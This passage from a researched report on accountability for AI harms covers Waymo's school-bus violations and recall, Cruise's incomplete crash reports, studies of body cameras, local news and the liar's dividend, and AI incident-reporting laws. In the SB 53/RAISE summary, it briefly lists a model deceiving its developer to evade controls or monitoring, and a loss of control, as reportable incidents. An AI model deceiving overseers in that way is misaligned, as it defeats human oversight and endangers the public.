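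The public learned of this from a bystander's video that the local television station WXIA-TV aired that month, according to Michigan Public (2025). According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. Waymo's account could explain why the car started moving, because it approached from the right and the stop arm was on the left, but not why it kept going once it reached the arm.

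NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. It had one media report of an incident and none from Waymo. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

### What Austin's buses recorded

The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District to check the cameras on its buses. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. Yet the footage showed 20 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles, beginning in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

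The district uses these cameras to fine motorists, through a process described in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Software flags possible violations, and staff at the company BusPatrol discard clips that don't appear to show an offence. District police then make the final decision and post any citation to the vehicle's registered owner. The process works even when a car has no driver, because the police only need to know who owns it.

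The cameras now catch a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district began working with BusPatrol, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Twenty Waymo cars could easily go unnoticed among thousands of other vehicles until someone looked for them.

Austin was in a much stronger position than Amazon's delivery drivers or the girls at Sixth Ward because it held the video and had its own police and lawyers.

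In a letter on 5 November, Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

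The district could threaten to sue, but it could not order the cars off the road. Its tickets were $300 each, so 19 would cost Waymo $5,700. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo had refused "numerous requests" to stop, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

### The recall

The district's letter soon reached NHTSA. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, emailed Waymo about it. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped operating during the times the district had asked it to, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it would file a recall.

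Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. The company might have done so without the email, because its engineers had found a fault in October and had already changed the software. But the recall required Waymo to explain the fault publicly, which the district had no power to demand.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause, which nobody could have worked out from the bus videos alone. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way. The fix gave priority to staying still while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

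The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage. Waymo had updated them all between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the report. It said there had been no collisions and that it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

These figures don't account for all the violations Austin had recorded. The district had already counted 19, the earliest in August, before Waymo had widely deployed the faulty release. Waymo dates the first known incident caused by the fault to 22 September. Some of the unaccounted-for violations may not have led to a citation, but the August ones probably had another cause, which the update may not have fixed.

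NHTSA did not rely on Waymo's summary. On 3 December it sent the company NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions and demands for records. For each incident, it wanted:

- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it
- any video of remote staff helping the car
- a reconstruction showing the path the car had planned and what it expected other road users to do
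- an explanation of the decision that led to the violation

Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer questions, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The power to compel answers gave far more audit access than anyone obtained to the gun detector at Kenwood or to Amazon's cameras.

### Violations after the fix

The district prematurely wrote in its November letter that the updates were "clearly not working". On 5 November, the date of its reassuring letter, Waymo began installing the update described in the recall report, and it took 12 days to finish. NewsNation reports that the latest violation the district had recorded by then was on 14 November, so the five cars may not have had the update yet. The district had better grounds to complain that Waymo had reassured it too early.

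Later violations are harder to excuse. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. Education Week reports that on 19 December another drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a bus. The district lent Waymo buses for a test in December, but by mid-January it had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

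The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, then opened its own investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were out.

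Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A bus camera could record all six vehicles passing, but only Waymo's records could show that its car had stopped, asked a remote assistant for help and received the wrong answer. The August fault alone can't explain this incident, because the assistant also made a mistake. Preventing a similar incident might require better training for assistants, a clearer picture on their screens, or software that doesn't let them direct a car past a bus with flashing lights.

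The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

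The fix could have helped even if most of the violations came after it. Suppose there were 1.5 violations per week for 13 weeks before the update, and half as many per week for 30 school weeks afterwards. There would be about 20 violations before the update and 22 or 23 after it, even though the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA's finding does show that the problem continued. To find out whether it got better, the public would need the number of incidents and the distance driven in each period.

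Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin but marks both the manufacturer's count of incidents and the total as confidential. The national investigation has therefore given the regulator much more information than the district had, but the public can check little more than before.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a working camera and someone to review the clip.

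### Why no crash meant no report

NHTSA already collected reports about automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names. It covers self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control their speed while a person supervises. NHTSA publishes the data.

A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report just because the software handed control back to a driver right before impact, as Truck Driver News' *Automated vehicles face new crash reporting review* explains.

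NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. The older rules in this table combine the deadlines in NHTSA (2021) with a five-day rule that Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, describes:

| Incident involving a self-driving car | Rules before June 2025 | Rules since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within 1 day, update after 10 days | Report within 5 days |
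| An airbag inflates, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A less serious crash damages property | Monthly report | Monthly report, if the damage meets certain conditions |
| The car passes a stopped school bus without a crash | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program but misses* criticised the amendment for dropping some previously required reports and doing little about underreporting by companies.

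The last row of the table is most relevant to the school bus incidents. Like OSHA's rules for serious workplace injuries, the order requires a report only after physical harm or damage. Through its own monitoring, Waymo identified the first incident caused by the August fault, but the order did not require the company to report it. Federal law separately requires manufacturers to report a safety defect, but only after they determine that the defect exists.

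On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). If the car had narrowly missed the child, Waymo would not have had to report anything. The Austin district's cameras filled this gap by recording dangerous driving whether or not anyone was hurt.

NHTSA could fill this gap more widely by requiring companies to report every known pass of a stopped school bus. In December, the agency asked Waymo about incidents that were not reportable under the order, so Waymo had to collect this information for at least one investigation.

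### What Cruise left out

A company can also report a crash but leave out the worst part. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

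The car's cameras recorded all of this. Cruise employees showed the video to officials the next day, including some from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. The department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording.

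In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, said Cruise's employees had intended to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. The employees knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, leaving officials to notice it for themselves.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. An official who read them would have known that the car had hit a pedestrian, but not that it had moved again with her underneath.

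| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

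The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Although the crash had drawn national attention, the quickest and most serious sanction came from a state body. It suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, so the company could no longer run driverless cars in California. The federal penalties took about a year.

The duty to report still allowed the federal government to punish Cruise for what it had concealed without first proving that its software was defective. But the duty alone did not bring the dragging to light. The California department learned of it from another agency, and investigators needed a recording to check the company's account.

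The Austin school district had its own recording, so Waymo could not obscure what its cars had done there in the same way. But the district had to rely on what Waymo said about the software, and the Standing General Order gave it no right to a report. If Waymo had been required to tell the district which cars had received the update and when, the district would have known on 5 November that the updates had only just begun.

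### Does Waymo's safety record answer the complaint?

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, by the company's own figures, they have 80% fewer injury crashes, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, points out in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision, and says the company is confident that its cars are safer around school buses too.

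The injury figures support Waymo's refusal to stop operating at bus times, because if its passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, those drivers might have hit more pedestrians. Waymo's violations are also few compared with those of human drivers, who illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States. Five other vehicles did so in the January incident.

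A car with an excellent injury record can still be bad at stopping for school buses, since most illegal passes hurt nobody. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. Testing that claim requires comparing illegal passes, not injuries.

As a rough comparison, Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 42 million illegal passes would be about 13 per million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 26 million miles in the 13 weeks before the district's November letter. Austin counted 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. If all 25 happened in that period, Waymo's rate would be about one per million miles.

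This comparison may overstate Waymo's apparent advantage, because the mileage covers every city where its cars operate while the violations come from only two school districts. If Austin and Atlanta accounted for a tenth of the mileage, the rate there would be nearly ten violations per million miles, not far below the estimate for human drivers. That estimate also comes from a survey, and bus cameras may miss some violations or catch ones that a survey would not.

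Tickets also affect human drivers and robotaxis differently. Austin's transport director credited the fall in violations partly to fewer repeat offenders, which suggests that many people who receive a $300 ticket are more careful next time. A Waymo car will not improve after a ticket until engineers change its software, and thousands of cars can make the same mistake in the meantime. But one good update can correct them all within days, which no school district could achieve with human drivers.

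NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus. If Waymo published these counts for the months before and after the update, along with the violations in each period, parents in Austin could see whether it had worked.

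## What studies show about video, local news and denial

Austin's school district could challenge Waymo because it had its own recordings, and it looked for them after a robotaxi in Atlanta appeared on local television. Footage and local news coverage also helped expose several of the wrongful arrests. Researchers have studied the effects of video and local news, but mostly on police officers and ordinary companies, so only some of their results apply to AI harms.

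### Do body cameras change how police behave?

Supporters of police body cameras hoped that officers who knew they were on video would use less force. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and left the other 1,035 without them. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups afterwards would probably come from the cameras.

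The police introduced the cameras in stages from June 2015, and the researchers followed each district for at least seven months. Officers assigned cameras uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers followed their assignments.

The cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force. The best estimate was an increase of 74 incidents per 1,000 officers per year, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of about 97 to an increase of about 245. Complaints from the public, arrests for disorderly conduct and court outcomes didn't change significantly either.

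Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons the trial could have missed a real effect. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so many officers without cameras worked beside a colleague who had one. But force and complaints did not fall in either group after the cameras arrived. Officers may also have already expected bystanders to film them. If so, body cameras should matter more at night, when fewer bystanders are recording, but the researchers found no effect then either.

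The researchers relied on officers' own reports of force. If cameras led officers to report incidents they would previously have hidden, this could conceal a fall in the actual number. The researchers thought a large hidden effect was implausible, but their data could not rule it out.

Results elsewhere vary. A review by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, found positive, negative and null effects and concluded that it is still unclear whether body cameras reduce the use of force. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, classes New York's body cameras as ineffective, based on one study with mixed results.

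These findings are about deterrence, which is a small part of what cameras could do about AI harms. An officer who trusts a false gun alert may believe that drawing a weapon is necessary, and the camera gives that officer no reason to stop. The Kenwood footage was useful because it confirmed Taki Allen's account, which a camera can do even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

### Recordings the public never sees

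In Suffolk County, New York, a human rights commission that reviews police misconduct cases found 83 incidents over 12 months in which officers failed to turn on their cameras, according to Newsday. The commission agreed with the police department's internal investigators in 87.4% of the 268 cases it reviewed, but could not agree when investigators found a complaint unsubstantiated because video or sound was missing. The department agreed to treat failure to turn on a camera as a separate allegation, since officers could otherwise benefit from leaving their cameras off.

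Even when a recording exists, police may not release it. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, looked at every killing it could find by American police in June 2022 and counted 79 with body-camera footage. A year and a half later, police had released footage from 33 of them, or about 42%.

These cases involved deaths, which attract far more attention than a wrongful search or a few hours in handcuffs. Police may well release footage of less serious incidents even less often, although they may have fewer reasons to withhold it when nobody faces a murder charge. ProPublica's count covers only one month and doesn't measure how often police give footage privately to a family or a court.

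Rules requiring police to release footage seem to help. ProPublica found that in 14 of the deaths, the police released footage because a law or department policy required it. Seattle's policy requires release within 72 hours of a critical incident, and California law allows 45 days. Without a deadline, a department that expects criticism can wait until reporters have moved on to another story.

Releasing video can also lead to changes that no court ordered. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, banned no-knock warrants and adopted a new policy on people in a mental health crisis. A local advocate credited body-camera video with documenting what officers had been doing wrong.

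### Complaints with and without video

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints about the city's police. It is independent of the department and can examine footage the public has not seen, so its records are a better test of whether video helps establish facts.

The clearest comparison comes from the years when only some officers had cameras. In *CCRB Issues Report on NYPD Body-Worn Camera Program* (2020), the board analysed more than 300 investigations in which it had obtained body-camera footage:

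| Result | With body-camera footage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Board could not determine whether misconduct occurred | 23% of complaints | 51% of complaints |
| Board substantiated an allegation of discourtesy | 56% of allegations | 19% of allegations |
| Board substantiated an allegation of offensive language | 37% of allegations | 15% of allegations |

The first row compares these cases with ones that had no video of any kind. The other two rows show the value of sound, which street surveillance cameras usually don't record. Without sound, an investigator looking into an alleged insult often has only the officer's word against the complainant's.

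Footage also clears officers. The board's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) describes a woman who said an officer had grabbed her shirt and pulled her off the steps of her building. The video showed him taking her hand, and she then stood up and walked away. In another case, video helped prove a woman's complaint against an officer who put his foot in her doorway and entered her home without a warrant while she told him not to come in.

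The board's recent figures look more dramatic but are much less informative, because a couple of complaints can move the substantiation rate for cases without video from zero to a half. In December 2025 the board substantiated allegations in 49% of investigations with video and 0% of those without. It completed 190 investigations that month and substantiated 92. For those 92 to be 49% of the cases with video, there must have been between 186 and 189 such cases, which leaves at most four without. According to the board's November 2025 report, the October rate was higher without video (50%) than with it (46%). The July 2026 report shows that in June the rate was again 0% without video, compared with 40% with it.

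Cases without video have become rare because the department now equips more than 24,000 people with cameras. The board collected body-camera footage in 93% of full investigations, according to its annual report for 2025.

Even the older comparison may overstate the effect of video, because strong complaints are more likely to have it. Someone who knows the time, the street and the officer's name gives investigators enough to find the right recording. The monthly report describes a woman who could say only that four white officers had come to her home sometime in a particular month. The board found a visit by two officers, neither of them white, and could not identify anyone to hold responsible. With so little detail, her complaint was hard both to prove and to match with a recording.

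An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the board receives 100 detailed complaints and 100 vague ones, and that it substantiates 60% of the detailed complaints and 20% of the vague ones whether or not it has video. It finds video for 90 of the detailed complaints and 30 of the vague ones:

| | Detailed complaints | Vague complaints | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 90 | 30 | 54 + 6 = 60 of 120, or 50% |
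| Without video | 10 | 70 | 6 + 14 = 20 of 80, or 25% |

Complaints with video succeed twice as often, although in this example the video makes no difference at all.

A Chicago study, *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021), largely avoids this problem because 22 police districts received cameras at different times. Whether an officer had a camera depended mainly on the district and the date, not on the strength of the complaint. After cameras arrived, investigators dismissed significantly fewer complaints for lack of evidence and disciplined officers significantly more often. Racial disparities among complaints dismissed for lack of evidence also faded. This is good evidence that video itself helps people prove misconduct.

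In New York, investigators' average wait for a response to a footage request rose from 20 business days at the end of 2018 to about 40 by July 2019, and the backlog reached nearly 800 requests. In 2021, the city's Department of Investigation recommended giving the board direct access to the police video platform. At the end of 2025, the board was still waiting for the police to fulfil 140 requests, 33 of which were at least 90 days old.

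Video also can't help much if the complainant drops out. In 2025 the board closed 5,716 complaints and fully investigated 2,073. It couldn't investigate another 2,703, typically because it couldn't get a statement. It substantiated 990, about 17% of the complaints it closed.

The police commissioner then decides on any punishment. The commissioner imposed the discipline the board recommended in 56% of cases in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 83% in 2025. Late recommendations explain this swing better than cameras, which were already widespread throughout the period. In 2024 the department declined to pursue 794 cases because the board's recommendation had arrived too close to the legal deadline, compared with 134 in 2025. Slow access to footage can therefore delay a case until the department drops it, even if the recording proves the misconduct.

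The city's largest police union, the Police Benevolent Association, argues that much of this misconduct is trivial. By its count, 42% of substantiated allegations in 2025 concerned failing to hand over a business card, minor discourtesy or turning on a body camera late. The union counted 2,180 substantiated allegations, well below the board's 3,156, so the percentage may not hold for the whole year. The union is right that a substantiated complaint need not involve serious harm, but turning on a camera late matters when the missing footage contains the act in dispute.

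For AI harms, the New York and Chicago results apply best to what officers do after software has directed them to someone. Video would help show whether an officer searched a student at Kenwood or ignored Robert Dillon's protests. It would help little with a complaint about the facial recognition search, because that happened at a desk.

### When a local newspaper closes

News coverage is harder to study than cameras because researchers can't randomly assign newspapers to towns. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) used newspaper closures as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that resembles an experiment they might have designed. They compared violations of the law at publicly traded companies' local facilities, such as factories and warehouses, before and after a local newspaper closed.

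After a local newspaper closed, violations at facilities in the area rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. For an area with 1,000 violations and $10 million in penalties, that would be about 11 more violations and $1.5 million more in penalties. Penalties rose much more than violations, which may mean that the misconduct became more serious.

A weak local economy could both close a newspaper and lead a struggling factory to cut corners on safety, so the closure might coincide with the extra violations without causing them. Heese and colleagues tested for this and report that economic conditions, the local level of fraud and the condition of the companies did not explain the result. Without random assignment, some other difference could still explain it.

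The study counts only violations that someone in authority found. Reporters sometimes alert regulators to a problem, so a closure could also mean that more misconduct goes undetected. In that case the true increase would be larger than 1.1%.

The effect on AI harms could be smaller, because a listed company has a share price and customers to protect, while a school district will have much the same pupils next year regardless of news coverage. The effect could also be larger, because factories are inspected even without press attention, while nobody regularly inspects a school's gun detector or a police department's facial recognition searches. A reporter may be the only outsider who asks about them.

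Local journalists did much of this work in the known cases. Broadcasters publicised Lipps's arrest, the video of Dillon's arrest and the Waymo car in Atlanta, so a town without a newspaper may still get scrutiny. Allen's account appeared in The Baltimore Banner, which began publishing only in 2022.

New outlets have not kept up with closures. According to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), 238 US counties, about one in 13, had no locally based news source in October 2026. Nearly three newspapers a week had closed over the previous year. Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026) reports that 26 counties joined that group in that year, the largest rise in at least five years. In southern Illinois, closures left a 130-mile stretch across five counties with essentially no local journalism.

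A county can also have a news outlet but nobody who reports on its schools. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) found that nearly 77% of counties produced no local education coverage from January to March 2026. The group campaigns for support for local journalism, and its figure covers only three months, but even half that share would leave many school boards without a reporter at their meetings. If a weapons detector in one of those counties led police to pursue a pupil, the incident might never reach a national database, because the editors of such databases rely heavily on news reports.

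### The liar's dividend

Video and news coverage put pressure on a responsible party only if people believe them. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the "liar's dividend". As the public learns that AI can fabricate convincing recordings, a person caught on a real recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake, even when the evidence is complete and public.

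*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The researchers then showed some participants an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake.

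One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician, compared with no response. The increases are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. Psychologists often call 0.2 a medium-sized effect.

| Statement | Date | Participants who read the remarks | Participants who watched them |
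|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | February 2021 | 0.19 | No significant effect |
| Nobody can tell what is true | November 2022 | 0.24 | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind this | February 2021 | 0.15 | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind this | November 2022 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Among people who read the remarks in the first experiment, about 44% opposed a politician who stayed silent, and 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the story was false. A single false statement therefore reduced opposition by about a quarter. Among people who watched the video, it did not reduce opposition in three of the four comparisons.

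This makes the release of footage more important. Police had video of all 79 killings that ProPublica counted, but in 46 cases they kept it private, so the public had only written or spoken accounts. A false denial is most likely to work when the public has no video. At Kenwood, the public had only Allen's account until the police released the video. After that, anyone who denied that officers had drawn their guns would have had to claim that the department's own recording was fake.

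The experiments do not show that deepfakes have made lying much easier. One compared claiming that a story was misinformation with plainly denying it. The misinformation claim worked slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed, and a plain denial may work nearly as well.

The results also concern politicians and voters, while a police chief or a software company has fewer loyal supporters to rally and may most need to persuade a judge or a city council. Participants saw one statement and no reply to it, but a court can demand the original file and question the person who recorded it.

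### Does better AI video weaken the result?

Schiff and colleagues ran their last video experiment in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing video made entirely by AI. Participants probably resisted the denials because they thought video was hard to fake. People who now see realistic AI clips every day have much less reason to think so.

The one successful denial of a video came in that last experiment. It could be an early sign of this change, but politics explains it better. Only the attack on opponents worked, and the experiment took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties were strong. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown, as the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. But if awareness were the cause, the statement that nobody can tell what is true should have gained most from it, and that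 statement had no significant effect on people who saw the video. Repeating the experiment now, with participants who know what current software can do, would show whether video still has its advantage.

Public figures have begun to dismiss real videos as AI-generated. In September 2025, President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House was probably made by AI. Nobody was harmed, and the contradiction was easy to spot because his staff had already told a reporter that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance.

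Tesla made a similar argument in a case over the death of Walter Huang, who was killed in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while its Autopilot system was steering. His family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded claims he had made about the system. Tesla's lawyers said that Musk could not remember the details and that famous people like him are often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 a California judge called this argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. The court could test the claim by questioning Musk, which a newspaper reader can't do.

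Fake video has also appeared in court. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted what looked like a recording of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed oddities such as repeated facial expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the case in September 2025. Her ruling shows that a judge can catch a crude fake by watching closely, but it is little evidence that judges would catch better ones, and courts can't count the fakes they miss.

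In the cases from schools, police departments and roads, the people responsible have mostly relied on defences older than the claim that footage is fake. Neither Baltimore County's police nor Waymo called the footage fake, and the principal at Sixth Ward Middle School had no pictures to dispute. Missing evidence has so far been a bigger obstacle to accountability than false claims of fakery, at least in cases that became public.

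Bystander video could become easier to deny before police video does. A police department can hardly disown a recording from its own cameras, which its evidence system logs when an officer uploads it. A clip that a shopper posts online has no such record, and social media sites and messaging apps often strip out details such as when and where it was filmed. The shopper may not be able to afford an expert to show that the clip is genuine. Keeping the original file on the phone is free and gives an expert much more to examine than a copy shared online.

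## Who must report AI incidents, and which ones databases record

An outside investigator may never see even an undisputed recording unless someone has a duty to report the incident. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI incident reports. The two American laws apply only to companies that train the largest AI models, so they don't require school districts, employers or police departments to report anything.

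### Four reporting duties

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

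- A frontier model causes a catastrophe, meaning that it materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed.
- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to injury or death.
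- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance, is broader. It covers incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include some software for hiring and policing. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

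| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Vendors of high-risk systems |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Without undue delay | 15 days after learning of it, 10 days for a death, 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach |
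| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A national regulator, or the AI Office for some vendors |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 | In practice, 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

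Both American laws also give developers 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Two of the start dates reflect changes made in 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as Article 73's start date. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 73 itself, which has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

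The public will see little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028. Someone harmed by a model probably could not tell whether the totals included their case.

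EU reports go to authorities rather than the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that no European body has a mandate to combine them. They found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, although sector rules such as the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles cover some AI systems.

Both American laws also let members of the public report incidents. The state offices must review developers' reports, but can choose whether to review those from the public.

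### Would they cover a false alert, an arrest or a rejection?

Suppose a false gun alert like Kenwood's, a wrongful arrest like Robert Dillon's and an unfair rejection by hiring software had happened where these laws applied and were in force.

| Harm | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False gun alert at a school | No report | No report, unless the detector uses a covered general-purpose model and the harm is serious enough | Probably no report |
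| Arrest after a false facial recognition match | No report | No report, for the same reason | Probably a report |
| Rejected job applicant | No report | Possibly, if a covered model ranked the applicants and the rejection was unlawful | A report only if the rejection broke rules such as those against discrimination |

The American laws would not cover any of the three cases, even if a frontier model had made the mistake, because none involves a catastrophe, a stolen model or a model that deceived its developer. Many similar cases would not add up to a catastrophe either, because the 50-person threshold applies to a single incident. If one facial recognition program led to 60 separate wrongful arrests, each arrest would count as its own incident and fall below the threshold.

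The false gun alert falls into a gap in the European law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education and law enforcement among the high-risk areas, and a weapons detector that sends police to a school involves both, but neither category in the Act mentions detecting weapons. The education category covers admissions, assessment and monitoring for cheating in exams, while the law enforcement category covers tools such as those that assess evidence or the risk of reoffending.

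The Act lists facial recognition searches as high-risk, and a wrongful arrest could breach fundamental rights. The vendor may never hear about the arrest, so Article 26 also requires deployers to tell the vendor and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. Police can leave out sensitive operational data. Reporting also depends on police recognising that something went wrong. Fargo's police initially said they had used the right safeguards in the Lipps case, and a department that believes this would see no incident to report.

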